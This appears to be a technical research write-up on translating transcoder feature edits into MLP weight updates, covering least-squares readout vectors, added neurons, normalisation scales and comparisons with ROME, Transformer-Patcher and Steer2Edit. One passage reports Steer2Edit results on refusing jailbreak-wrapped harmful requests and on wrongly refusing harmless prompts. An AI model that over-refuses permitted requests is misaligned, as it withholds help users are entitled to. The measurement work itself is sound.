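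A dot product of 0.3 is large for unrelated directions. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in a space of that size typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016. Even overlaps this small add up across features. If 128 features were active at similar strengths and pointed in random directions, their combined contribution along d̂ on every token would typically be √128/64, or about 18% of one feature's activation.

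Real decoder directions are not randomly spread. In the sparse autoencoders that *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines, some features have few near neighbours while others sit in dense clusters. In one comparison, steering along a crowded direction pushed the model across a refusal threshold at a much lower strength than steering along an isolated one, and this difference could be predicted from the decoder matrix before any steering. Projection is a different operation from steering, but it also acts on a direction that other features may share. Checking a feature's nearest neighbours takes one matrix multiplication and seems worth doing before any projection.

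*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) uses a projection edit called ProFS to make models less toxic. ProFS estimates a toxic subspace from differences between embeddings, then projects that subspace out of the MLP's value weights. The differences also contain a component that encodes general syntax and meaning, so ProFS removes their mean direction before estimating the subspace to keep the edit from removing that component.

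A feature edit could use the same precaution. In the example above, d̂ − 0.3 d_j is perpendicular to d_j, so projecting out that direction leaves feature j intact. However, this no longer removes feature i completely, because each unit of its activation leaves 0.3 units along d_j. It is feasible to protect a handful of important neighbours this way, but not all of them, because a transcoder can have 131,072 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and no direction is perpendicular to all of their decoders if those decoders span the space.

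*Steer2Edit* derives the same input vector, W_outᵀ d̂, in a different way. It chooses the input direction that makes the update's effect correlate as strongly as possible with the weights' existing output along the steering direction. The correlation is perfect for this vector because its dot product with h equals that output. For a transcoder feature, though, the total output along d_i is only a substitute for the activation z_i(x).

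If w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular and equally long in the two-neuron example, the projection has r = (1/2, 1/2). It applies 1/2, 1 and 1/2 of the removal on the three inputs, which leaves half of the squared target unexplained, compared with a third for least squares. Without a ridge term, least squares never does worse than the projection on the text used for fitting, because the projection is one of the possible choices of r.

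The projection is a worse translation of the feature, but it can also remove the part of the feature's effect that the transcoder missed, which an exact translation would leave in place. It may therefore be the better edit for a researcher who wants to remove a direction from the layer's output and has checked that little else uses it.

### Matching a single input

Sometimes the researcher only needs to change the layer's output on one particular input, with hidden activations h, by a given vector v. Then

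ΔW = v hᵀ / ‖h‖²

does so exactly, since multiplying it by h gives v. Among all the matrices that produce this change, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. It is also what the ridge formula gives for a sample of one token as λ shrinks to zero.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a closely related identity while studying how models use their prompts. Adding context to a prompt changes the attention output that reaches the MLP. They show that a change to the MLP's first weight matrix can have exactly the same effect with the context absent. Let a be the attention output without the context, and a + Δa the output with it. Leaving out residual connections, the smallest change that gives the first matrix W the same output is

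ΔW = (W Δa) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This update also has rank one and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a. The algebra is the same, but the update acts on W_in instead of W_out, so it does not directly edit a feature's output. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with context and with updated weights differed by only about 0.000001. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and again finds a rank-one update.

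On any other hidden vector h′, the single-input edit adds v multiplied by (h · h′)/‖h‖². With ReLU neurons, activations are never negative, so this multiplier is never negative either, and it is zero only if no neuron is active on both inputs. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. If two unrelated inputs each activate a random set of that size, with all active neurons at equal strength, an edit made for one input adds between 10% and 50% of v to the layer's output on the other.

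This makes the formula suitable for a diagnostic test, such as checking whether a change at this layer can alter the model's answer to one prompt. It would also work for a feature that always fires on nearly the same h, provided the hidden vectors of other text are nearly perpendicular to h. A semicolon detector might nearly meet the first condition, but the surrounding text changes h even when the token is the same. ROME therefore averages its chosen hidden vector over random prefixes, and multiplies it by C⁻¹ to reduce the overlap with ordinary text.

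An edit weighted by C⁻¹ can still damage the model. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, used the weighted formula to fix four kinds of error in an English–German translation model. The model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 32.9 to 28.4, 19.0, 17.4 and 31.2 after the respective edits. Randomly setting part of each update to zero brought the scores back to between 29.8 and 32.6, and the edit still fixed at least 80% of the test cases for three of the four kinds of error. In the runs with this random step, estimating C from a million hidden vectors instead of 100,000 gave similar results, so a larger sample is unlikely to prevent all the damage when the edit itself is based on a single example.

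Finding one matrix that works for many inputs again requires least squares. Dherin and colleagues had the same problem because their exact update differs for every query. To get one fixed update for a given context, they fitted a single matrix to the exact updates for up to 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. The matrix overfitted when they used few queries, and the gap between fitted and unseen queries narrowed as they added more. The experiment used a one-layer transformer and a simple regression task, so it supports the procedure but doesn't show how small U would be for a feature in a language model.

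### Several features at once

Suppose the edit involves features 1 to n, with target change z_1 δ_1 + … + z_n δ_n. The least-squares solution is

ΔW = δ_1 r_1ᵀ + … + δ_n r_nᵀ, with r_k = C⁻¹ E[h z_k]

Each feature's readout vector is the same whether the feature is edited alone or with others, because the solution depends linearly on the target. This also holds with a ridge term, as long as λ is the same for every feature. A researcher can therefore add or remove a feature without recomputing the other readout vectors. The researcher also doesn't need to run the text through the edited model again, because W_out acts after h, so the edit doesn't change this layer's hidden activations on a given text.

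Methods that insert several facts by exact constraint can fail when the facts' hidden vectors are linearly dependent, because the constraints can then contradict each other. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* describes a batch version of ROME whose formula requires these vectors to be linearly independent. Least squares has no such requirement, because it minimises a total error instead of imposing constraints.

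The rank of ΔW is n if the δ vectors are linearly independent and the readout vectors are too. Otherwise it can be lower. Two features that always fire in the same proportion have the same readout vector up to scale, so their edits combine into one rank-one term. The edits also combine if both features receive the same δ. In GPT-2 small, the rank cannot exceed 768, the number of rows in W_out, no matter how many features are edited.

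Errors need not add up in the same way. In the two-neuron example, feature ReLU(x1 − x2) has r = (2/3, −1/3) and feature ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has r = (1/3, 1/3). Each edit alone leaves a third of its squared target unexplained. But if both features receive the same δ, their readout vectors add up to (1, 0), which selects only the first neuron. The two activations also add up to h_1 on all three inputs, so the translation is exact. The errors cancel because the transcoder had split one neuron's activation between the two features. With different δ vectors the errors would not cancel completely, and with perpendicular ones the squared errors add.

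### Cross-layer transcoders

In a cross-layer transcoder, where one feature can write to several layers, an edit creates a target change z_i(x_ℓ) δ_m at each layer m that the feature writes to. Here x_ℓ is the MLP input at layer ℓ, where the feature takes its own input. Each target needs its own update,

ΔW_m = δ_m r_mᵀ, with r_m = C_m⁻¹ E[h_m z_i]

where ΔW_m is the change to layer m's output weights, and h_m and C_m are that layer's hidden activations and second-moment matrix. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLP layers, so translating an edit to a feature at the first of them could take 17 rank-one updates.

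A single r cannot work for all of them, because neurons in different layers respond to different things. A later layer also has no direct access to x_ℓ. Its input is the residual stream after the layers in between have added to it, and some of the information that determined z_i may be harder to recover from that. U will therefore probably rise with distance from layer ℓ, though a feature that the model keeps using could remain easy to read.

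The updates also interfere with each other. None of them changes x_ℓ, so z_i keeps its value on a given text. But changing the output of layer ℓ alters the hidden activations of every later layer, and readout vectors fitted to the unedited model no longer match them. Methods that spread new facts over several layers have the same problem. In the usual procedure, as *DOW-KE* (2026) describes it, the algorithm reruns the model after updating each layer to recompute the activations, then divides the remaining change evenly among the remaining layers. A cross-layer feature edit could use the same recomputation but would not need the even division, because the decoder directions already determine what each layer should add.

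More fundamentally, the target itself may be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, shows that these transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a single step. The fuller account on LessWrong describes a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the XORs computed in the first MLP layer and combined in the second. The trained transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features supplied the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

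To remove one of these features at run time, the target changes would subtract the XOR results in the first layer and the final answer in the second. But the real second layer computes the answer from the XOR results, so subtracting them already removes the answer, and the second target change subtracts it again. A weight edit might avoid this second subtraction, because r · h is zero when the neuron is silent, but that would count as an error when measured against the target change.

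The evidence from language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but per-layer transcoders trained the same way did not show this pattern. In preliminary tests on two other models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. A per-layer transcoder cannot take the same shortcut because each of its features contributes to only one layer. Editing one of these features therefore needs only one update.

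## Using the encoder direction: input weights and added neurons

The updates in the last section estimate a feature's activation from the hidden activations h. The transcoder computes that activation from x, as ReLU(e_i · x + b_i), and the encoder direction e_i has as many entries as a row of W_in. A researcher can therefore put e_i into the layer's input weights, either by adjusting existing neurons or by adding a new one. Adding a neuron gives an exact translation if the layer uses ReLU and has biases, but few recent models have such layers.

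### Adjusting the existing input weights

Let p be a vector with one entry per neuron, and replace W_in with W_in + p e_iᵀ. This rank-one update adds p_j (e_i · x) to the input of neuron j, before the nonlinearity. If the change is small, the layer's output changes by approximately

W_out (σ′(W_in x) ⊙ p) (e_i · x)

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is inactive, so for ReLU the formula is exact as long as the same neurons stay active.

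In the two-neuron example, suppose the edit doubles the feature with e = (1, 1) and b = −1, so that δ is its decoder direction, w_1 + w_2. With p = (1/2, 1/2), both neurons rise from 1 to 2 on the input (1, 1), which adds exactly δ. On the other two inputs e · x is 1 instead of 2, so the update adds half as much:

```
Input     e · x    Wanted (z)    Input weights    Added neuron
(1, 0)      1          0              1/2               0
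(1, 1)      2          1               1                1
(0, 1)      1          0              1/2               0
```

(The last column belongs to the construction described below.)

Removing the feature requires the opposite sign, p = (−1/2, −1/2), and the ReLU can block part of that change. On (1, 0), the first neuron falls from 1 to 1/2, but the second is already at zero and can't fall further, so the output changes by −w_1/2 instead of −(w_1 + w_2)/2. An update to W_out always adds a multiple of δ, whereas an update to W_in can also change the output in other directions.

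The larger problem is that the update p e_iᵀ has no threshold. A feature with a bias of −5 fires only when e_i · x is above 5. If the update's output is the right size at e_i · x = 6, it is still two thirds of that size at e_i · x = 4, where the feature is inactive.

If the layer has an input bias, also adding b_i p to it makes the neurons' inputs change by p (e_i · x + b_i), which is zero at the feature's threshold. In the example, this makes the removal exact on all three inputs, with p = (−1, −1). But on the input (0, 0), e · x + b is −1, so both neurons rise from 0 to 1 and the edit adds w_1 + w_2 where it should do nothing. A sparse feature is below its threshold on most tokens, so this kind of error could affect most of the model's input.

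Choosing p is also harder than choosing r. On any one input only the active neurons contribute, and a different set is active on the next input. If 10% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had a nonzero slope, 307 adjustable numbers would have to produce the 768 coordinates of δ. The best compromise again comes from least squares. Minimising the average squared difference between the first-order change and z_i δ gives A p = c, with

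A_jk = (w_j · w_k) E[(e_i · x)² σ′_j σ′_k]

c_j = (w_j · δ) E[(e_i · x) z_i σ′_j]

The matrix A depends on the feature, so the researcher has to build and invert a new one for each edit, whereas the same inverse of C works for every feature in a layer.

Input weights are better suited to making the layer behave as though its input were x + v, because the update only has to satisfy ΔW_in x = W_in v, which involves no nonlinearity. The updates that Dherin and colleagues derived for prompts have this form. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) turned them into lasting edits by fitting one matrix per layer, together with a constant shift, to many examples. They fitted the updates so that Gemma 3 1B, run without an instruction, reproduced the internal activations it had with the instruction. For adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers, ten examples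 were enough for the edited model to score 100% without the instruction. On naming a country's capital, it scored 47.6%, compared with 79.0% for the original model with the instruction.

They also wrote small made-up dictionaries into the weights. With 32 entries, the edited model answered 91% of queries correctly when the wording matched the queries used for fitting, but 42.7% when it didn't. A feature edit based on fitted input weights could fail in the same way if the text used for fitting were too narrow. The encoder direction carries less of this risk because the transcoder learned it from a large and varied sample.

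### Adding a neuron

The missing threshold is easy to supply if the layer can have one more neuron. Give the new neuron input weights e_i, input bias b_i and output weights δ. In a ReLU layer its activation is ReLU(e_i · x + b_i), so the edited layer computes

MLP(x) + ReLU(e_i · x + b_i) δ = MLP(x) + z_i(x) δ

This is the target change on every input. The match is exact for features of ReLU transcoders, the kind Dunefsky and colleagues used. In the two-neuron example, the new neuron produces 0, 1 and 0 (last column of the table above), which no change to W_out alone could achieve.

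The construction is still a pair of rank-one updates if we treat the added neuron as a spare one that the layer already had, with all its weights set to zero. If a is the vector with a 1 for that neuron and 0 elsewhere, the edit adds a e_iᵀ to W_in and δ aᵀ to W_out. The readout vector r is then a itself, so r · h is the neuron's coordinate of h, which now holds the feature's activation z_i(x).

Removing a feature, rescaling it or rewriting its decoder takes one added neuron. Changing its encoder direction or bias takes two, one to cancel the old feature and one to add the new version. In GPT-2 small, each added neuron takes 768 + 1 + 768 = 1,537 numbers to specify, fewer than the 3,840 needed for a rank-one update of W_out. Adding neurons also keeps the edit in one place, as in the transcoder.

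Some transcoders use a different gate. One added neuron cannot apply the TopK rule, so it also fires on tokens where the feature was positive but not among the k largest. Google's transcoders for its Gemma models, described in *Gemma Scope* (2024), use JumpReLU, which leaves a = e_i · x + b_i unchanged above a threshold θ and sets it to zero below. The output therefore jumps from 0 to θ, which no single ReLU can do. Two can come close:

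(1 − θ/ε) ReLU(a − θ) + (θ/ε) ReLU(a − θ + ε)

This equals a when a is at least θ, and zero when a is at most θ − ε. In the band between, it rises steeply instead of jumping. With θ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two neurons have output weights −9δ and 10δ, so the edit relies on large contributions cancelling. A smaller ε narrows the band but makes both weights larger in magnitude.

### Transformer-Patcher

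Researchers were editing models by adding neurons before transcoders existed. In *Transformer-Patcher*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) corrected a model's mistakes by adding a neuron to its last MLP layer for each wrong answer, or for each wrong token in a generated answer. The edited layer has the same equation as the one above, but they trained the new neuron's input weights, bias and output weights while keeping the original weights frozen.

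Transformer-Patcher's training loss has three parts. The first rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards the neuron for firing on the mistaken example. The third, the memory loss, penalises it for firing on stored inputs from up to 40,000 unrelated examples. In a test on zsRE questions, a small model called BART made about 139 mistakes in each run. Transformer-Patcher corrected over 99% of them, and the patched model also answered 82% of paraphrases correctly. It kept 99.6% of its original accuracy on test questions.

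When Huang and colleagues left out the memory loss, the corrections still worked on 99% of the mistakes, but the model kept only 15.4% of its test accuracy. The neurons had the same structure in both versions, so putting an edit in its own neuron does not make the edit specific; that depends on when the neuron fires.

A feature edit can use the gate the transcoder has already learned. The transcoder's sparsity penalty plays a similar role to the memory loss, and it applies across the whole training text instead of a stored sample. However, Huang and colleagues trained each gate on the mistake it had to correct, whereas a transcoder feature may fire on a broader or narrower set of tokens than the researcher wants.

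In a longer run of 2,308 successive edits on zsRE, the model retained 97% of the corrections and 94.8% of its original test accuracy, and grew by 4.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest periodically fine-tuning the original model on the collected mistakes and then discarding the added neurons.

They chose the last layer because no later layer can cancel the neuron's effect there. Neurons in the two lowest decoder layers did not produce effective edits, and success on paraphrases rose from 74% in the third layer to 81% in the last. A feature edit has to stay in the layer on which the transcoder was trained, because the encoder direction only makes sense for that layer's input. The added neuron will reproduce T(x) there, but later layers may weaken its effect on the model's answer.

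### When the layer cannot grow

Software for running models often requires every MLP layer to have the same width. A researcher who adds a neuron to one layer can keep the widths equal by padding the other layers with neurons whose weights are all zero. If the width cannot change, the new neuron must replace an existing one.

Overwriting neuron j removes h_j w_j from the layer's output on every token. The average squared error this causes is

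E‖h_j w_j‖² = C_jj ‖w_j‖²

where C_jj is the j-th diagonal entry of the second-moment matrix. The cheapest neuron to overwrite is the one with the smallest value of this product. A neuron that fires often can still be cheap if its output weights are small.

The remaining neurons can make up for part of the loss. If they predict h_j by least squares, the researcher can add the corresponding multiples of w_j to their output columns. The error then falls to

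‖w_j‖² / (C⁻¹)_jj

where the denominator is the j-th diagonal entry of C⁻¹. Overwriting gives a smaller average error than the least-squares update of W_out if this cost is below U ‖δ‖² E[z_i²], the error which that update leaves.

Both neurons in the two-neuron example are needed. Suppose w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular and both have length one. Overwriting either neuron gives an error of 2/3, or 1/2 after the compensation, while the least-squares update for removing the feature gives an error of 2/9. A layer with thousands of neurons is more likely to contain one that does very little. But a neuron that never fires on the researcher's sample may still matter in a language or file format that the sample lacks, so the researcher needs to check the choice on varied text.

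### Smooth nonlinearities and gated layers

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. An added GELU neuron therefore only approximates the feature's gate. In the two-neuron example, it gives 0, 0.84 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 0, and on the input (0, 0) it gives −0.16. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by training their GELU neurons to receive inputs of −3 or less on unrelated text, which keeps their outputs within about 0.004 of zero.

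A transcoder feature gives no such margin, because many tokens may fall just short of its threshold. However, the researcher can sharpen the gate by multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by a number s, and dividing its output weights by s. The neuron then contributes

GELU(s (e_i · x + b_i)) δ / s

GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17, so the error in the amount delivered is at most about 0.17/s, or 0.01 when s = 16. The same method works for SiLU, another common smooth nonlinearity, with a maximum error of about 0.28/s. Very large values of s could cause problems if the model is later quantised, since quantisation stores weights at lower precision, often with one scale for a whole group of them.

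ReLU features are harder to copy into gated layers, where each neuron multiplies two numbers, g(W_gate x) and W_up x, and g is a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU or SiLU. The first factor should equal the feature's activation, and the second should always be 1. If the layer has no biases, the second factor is a linear function of x, so it cannot be 1 on every input, and there is also nowhere to put b_i.

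One option is to use e_i in both rows. With a sharp gate, the neuron's activation is then (e_i · x)² when e_i · x is positive and roughly zero otherwise. In the two-neuron example, scaled to be right on (1, 1), this gives 1/4, 1 and 1/4. These values are closer to the target than the 1/2, 1 and 1/2 from adjusting W_in, because squaring shrinks smaller values relative to larger ones. But squaring also distorts the feature on tokens where it should act. If the edit is right at e_i · x = 6, then at e_i · x = 17 it is nearly three times as strong as it would be for a linear feature with no bias.

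A better option may be to find a direction c for which c · x is close to 1 on ordinary text. Least squares gives

c = E[x xᵀ]⁻¹ E[x]

The new neuron then gets the gate row s(e_i + b_i c), the up row c and the output weights δ/s. If c · x is exactly 1, its contribution approaches z_i(x) δ as s grows. If c · x is 10% too large on some token, the bias is effectively 10% larger there, and so is the multiplier on the gate's output. The average squared error of the fit is

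1 − E[x]ᵀ E[x xᵀ]⁻¹ E[x]

so a researcher can check in advance whether the construction is worth trying. It fails if x averages to zero, because c is then zero as well. The two-neuron example can't show the benefit, since c and e happen to point the same way.

Mazzawi and colleagues also had to work around Gemma 3's lack of biases. They needed to add a constant vector to the layer's output, so they fitted a change to the output weights that approximates the vector using the hidden activations h. This applies the same idea to h instead of x.

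Gated layers do make one thing easier. Suppose the edit leaves W_gate alone and replaces W_up with W_up + q e_iᵀ. The hidden activations are linear in W_up x, so the output changes by exactly

W_out (g(W_gate x) ⊙ q) (e_i · x)

however large the update is. This avoids the problem of neurons crossing zero, but the amount still has no threshold of its own and varies with the existing gates.

### Matching the transcoder's units to the model's

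Even with correct formulas, an encoder direction e_i copied into the wrong place gives the wrong gate. Most recent models apply RMSNorm before each MLP layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. How e_i has to be rescaled depends on whether the transcoder reads the vector before or after the gain.

*Gemma Scope* documents this for the smallest Gemma 2 model. Its transcoders take their input just after the RMSNorm, but from a version of the model in which the gain has been moved into the MLP's input matrices, so their input doesn't include the gain. In the original model, the MLP receives each coordinate multiplied by its gain. The researcher therefore has to divide each entry of e_i by the gain for that coordinate before using e_i as a row of input weights.

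Training often introduces another scale. The *Gemma Scope* transcoders were trained on inputs and outputs divided by 48, the square root of this model's vector length. A researcher can undo this kind of scaling by multiplying the biases and thresholds by the same constant and leaving the encoder and decoder directions unchanged. Google's released sparse autoencoders already include this correction. A researcher who trains a new transcoder and forgets the correction would get a neuron whose threshold is 48 times too small.

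The new neuron's output weights are harder to set in Gemma. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) explains that RMSNorm rescales the output of each MLP layer as well as its input. *Gemma Scope* trained its MLP autoencoders on the output after this second normalization and trained the transcoders in nearly the same way, so the decoder directions probably belong after it too, whereas the new neuron's output weights act before it.

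The normalisation also divides by the size of the layer's output, which varies from token to token, so dividing δ by the second gain is not enough. A neuron calibrated for an average token adds about half the intended amount where the output is twice as large. Adding a vector also shrinks the rest of the output. If the added vector is perpendicular to the rest and 30% as long, the normalisation scales both down by about 4%. No fixed set of output weights avoids this, because the normalised vector always has the same size before the gain is applied, and the target may require a different size.

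Some evidence suggests that edits can work despite the second normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that, for a Gemma-style block, rank-one updates to W_gate and W_up, together with a change to the normalisation's gain, can exactly reproduce the effect of a piece of context on a single token. The proof requires that no coordinate of the MLP's normalised output is zero. Mazzawi and colleagues found that they could make their lasting edits by changing only the weight matrices, without changing the gain. Neither result concerns transcoder features. An edit based on a transcoder feature has to be right on all tokens, including those where it should do nothing.

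Gemma 3 has the same arrangement of normalisation steps. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These transcoders also read the vector just after the first RMSNorm and use JumpReLU. A neuron added to Gemma 3 would therefore have to approximate a jump and compensate for a missing bias and a varying output scale.

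Qwen-3 looks like an easier place to start. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts transcoders and their features, lists one Qwen-3 4B transcoder as reading the MLP's own input, after the normalisation and its gain, so the encoder direction should need no rescaling. Qwen-3 has no normalisation after the MLP, so δ can go directly into the output weights. Mao and colleagues report that the transcoders in this collection use plain ReLU and cover every layer of four Qwen-3 models. The remaining obstacle is that Qwen-3's MLP layers are gated and have no biases, so the edit still depends on finding a good c.

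Researchers can catch most mistakes of this kind by running the edited model on a few thousand tokens and comparing the new neuron's activation with the transcoder's z_i(x). A constant ratio other than 1 suggests a forgotten scale factor, while a ratio that varies by token suggests a problem with the gate or the normalisation.

### Input directions from a steering vector

*Steer2Edit*, which turns steering vectors into rank-one updates, is the closest published relative of these edits. It starts from a steering vector v, the difference between a layer's average output on responses that show a behaviour and on responses that don't. It then edits two kinds of component, the output matrices of individual attention heads and the output columns of individual MLP neurons. Each component's weights W receive an update

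ΔW = λ u kᵀ

The method sets u to v, scaled to length one, so that the update changes the output only along v. It sets k to Wᵀv, also scaled to length one, so that the update tracks the component's existing output along v.

The size λ depends on the cosine g between v and the component's average output. If |g| is below a threshold ρα, the component stays as it was. Otherwise

λ = sign(g) (|g| − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α))

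where ρ limits the overall size of the edit and α controls how many components it leaves out. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.8, a component with g = 0.3 gets no update and one with g = 0.5 gets λ = 2.25. The researchers chose ρ and α by testing a small grid of values on held-out data.

They tested three behaviours: refusing harmful requests despite jailbreak prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, preferring true answers to plausible false ones, and reasoning in fewer tokens. The comparison methods add a steering vector while the model runs. At matched accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, *Steer2Edit* beat the best of them by an average of 17.2% on refusals, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. The refusal results for two of the models show how much accuracy each method gave up:

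| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| | Uniform steering | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| | *Steer2Edit* | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| | Uniform steering | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| | *Steer2Edit* | 98.2% | 76.0% |

The steering rows give the strength with the highest refusal rate. On Llama 2 the edit was still expensive, costing 16 points of accuracy.

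A set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky provides a better test of specificity. The unedited Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 60.1% of them. After *Steer2Edit* it refused 66.4%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 49.9% to 88.1%. Steering at a strength that caused a similar rate of wrong refusals (65.8%) raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to only 60.5%.

Replacing k with the component's average input left Llama 2 7B refusing nearly as many harmful requests (87.9%) but lowered its benchmark accuracy from 28.0% to 21.8%. This supports the idea that an edit should act selectively, though mostly for attention heads, because a single MLP neuron has only one input, its activation h_j, and k is then just a plus or minus sign.

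Within an MLP layer, *Steer2Edit* instead gets its selectivity by changing some neurons more than others. Adding λ_j k_j u to column j of W_out, for every neuron j in the layer, is the same as adding u rᵀ to W_out with r_j = λ_j k_j. This has the same form as the least-squares update for a transcoder feature, so the two methods differ in how they choose u and r.

With a transcoder feature, u would become δ, taken from the table of edits instead of a difference between averages. The entries of r would also change. *Steer2Edit* gives a neuron a large entry if its output column lines up with v, regardless of what text activates it. A feature edit needs large entries for neurons whose activations help to predict z_i, including some that write in unrelated directions. In the two-neuron example, the feature ReLU(x1 − x2) has decoder direction w_1. If w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular, the cosine rule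 selects only the first neuron and leaves at least half of the squared target unexplained, while least squares leaves a third. T(x) already specifies the strength of the edit, so the grid search for ρ and α would no longer be needed to set it.

The encoder direction could serve as k only in an update to the layer's input matrices, because W_out takes hidden activations as input. In such an update, u would be the vector p from the start of this section, with one entry per neuron, and the update would have no threshold.

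A transcoder describes a single MLP layer, so using one would also restrict where the edit can act. For refusals and truthfulness, the best *Steer2Edit* configurations mostly changed a small number of attention heads, and editing MLP neurons alone gave much weaker results. Only shortening the reasoning depended mainly on MLP neurons, and those changes were spread across many layers. Even an accurate translation of one transcoder feature may therefore not be enough to change behaviours like refusal.

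## Editing only the neurons that carry the feature

A rank-one update of W_out usually changes every column, because the readout vector r has an entry for every neuron. If one neuron carries most of a feature, a much smaller edit may be enough. The researcher can replace that neuron's column w_j with w_j + αδ, for some number α, and leave the other columns unchanged. In GPT-2 small, this changes 768 weights instead of 2.36 million, and it has no effect on tokens where neuron j is inactive. Editing one column won't work for a feature that hundreds of neurons share, so it helps to count the neurons involved before choosing an edit.

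### Tests for a matching neuron

Two tests of whether a neuron carries the feature use only the weights. The first is the cosine between the encoder direction e_i and the neuron's row of W_in, and the second is the cosine between the decoder direction d_i and the neuron's column of W_out. Both should be high for the same neuron. In a gated layer, the sum or difference of the neuron's two input rows replaces the single row. Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP's output, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* divides the decoder directions by that normalisation's gain to make them comparable with the columns of W_out.

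High cosines rarely arise by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, where vectors have 2,560 entries, the best match among 20,000 random directions would reach only about 0.08. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore strong evidence that d_i and w_j are connected, but they are far from identical, since only about half of d_i's squared length lies along w_j (0.7² = 0.49). For this reason, the edit adds a multiple of δ to the column instead of deleting it, because deleting it would also remove everything else the neuron writes.

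Comparing activations on ordinary text is more informative, because it measures directly how well the edit would work. If neuron j alone has to supply the feature's activation, least squares gives

α = E[h_j z_i] / E[h_j²]

and the unexplained share of the target is

U = 1 − c², with c = E[h_j z_i] / √(E[h_j²] E[z_i²])

The number c is a correlation coefficient computed without subtracting the averages. The edit leaves 19% of the squared target unexplained if c is 0.9, and 51% if c is 0.7.

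The readout vector r from the full fit provides another test of whether one neuron or many carry the feature. Neurons differ in how strongly they fire, so the researcher should first multiply each entry r_j by the neuron's typical activation, √C_jj. One product much larger than the rest suggests that a single neuron carries the feature, while hundreds of similar size suggest that many neurons share it. But two neurons that nearly always fire together can receive large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel, which makes both look more important than they are.

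Refitting with a limited set of neurons S avoids this problem. The solution has the same form as before,

r_S = C_SS⁻¹ E[h_S z_i]

where h_S contains only the chosen neurons' activations and C_SS is the matching block of C. Copying those neurons' entries from the full r would be worse, because the full fit relied on the other neurons to correct their errors. GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons per layer, so trying every set is impractical. A researcher can instead add one neuron at a time, choosing whichever lowers U most, and watch how quickly U falls. In the two-neuron example, the best single neuron for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) leaves half of the squared target unexplained, while using both leaves a third.

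A sparse edit never fits the ordinary text in the fitting sample better than the full least-squares update does. It may still be preferable if its U is nearly as low, because it can only leak onto tokens where the chosen neurons fire, and anyone can inspect the few columns it changes.

### How many features match a neuron

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) has the most direct evidence on this. Its title continues "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". The paper calls a feature a "neuron feature" if both its cosines with the same neuron exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the 13 public transcoders it examines, which cover Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these features form a visibly separate cluster. The shares below are for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

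| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features fire, on average, over ten times as often as the others. A feature picked at random from the transcoder's list will probably not match a neuron. But researchers often pick features to edit because they were active on a particular token, and a feature picked that way is more likely than not to match one.

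This only applies to later layers. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron features climbs from near zero in the early layers to over 50% around the middle. The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In these, neuron features made up only 13% to 25% of activations at a threshold of 0.7.

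A neuron can write nearly the same vector as a feature but fire on different text, so matching only the output side is not enough. For 301 feature-neuron pairs in Gemma 3 4B with decoder cosines of at least 0.8, the paper measured how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature fired, using AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). The median was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7. The pairs were deliberately chosen to include encoder cosines as low as 0.3, so the 29% is not an estimate for neuron features in general.

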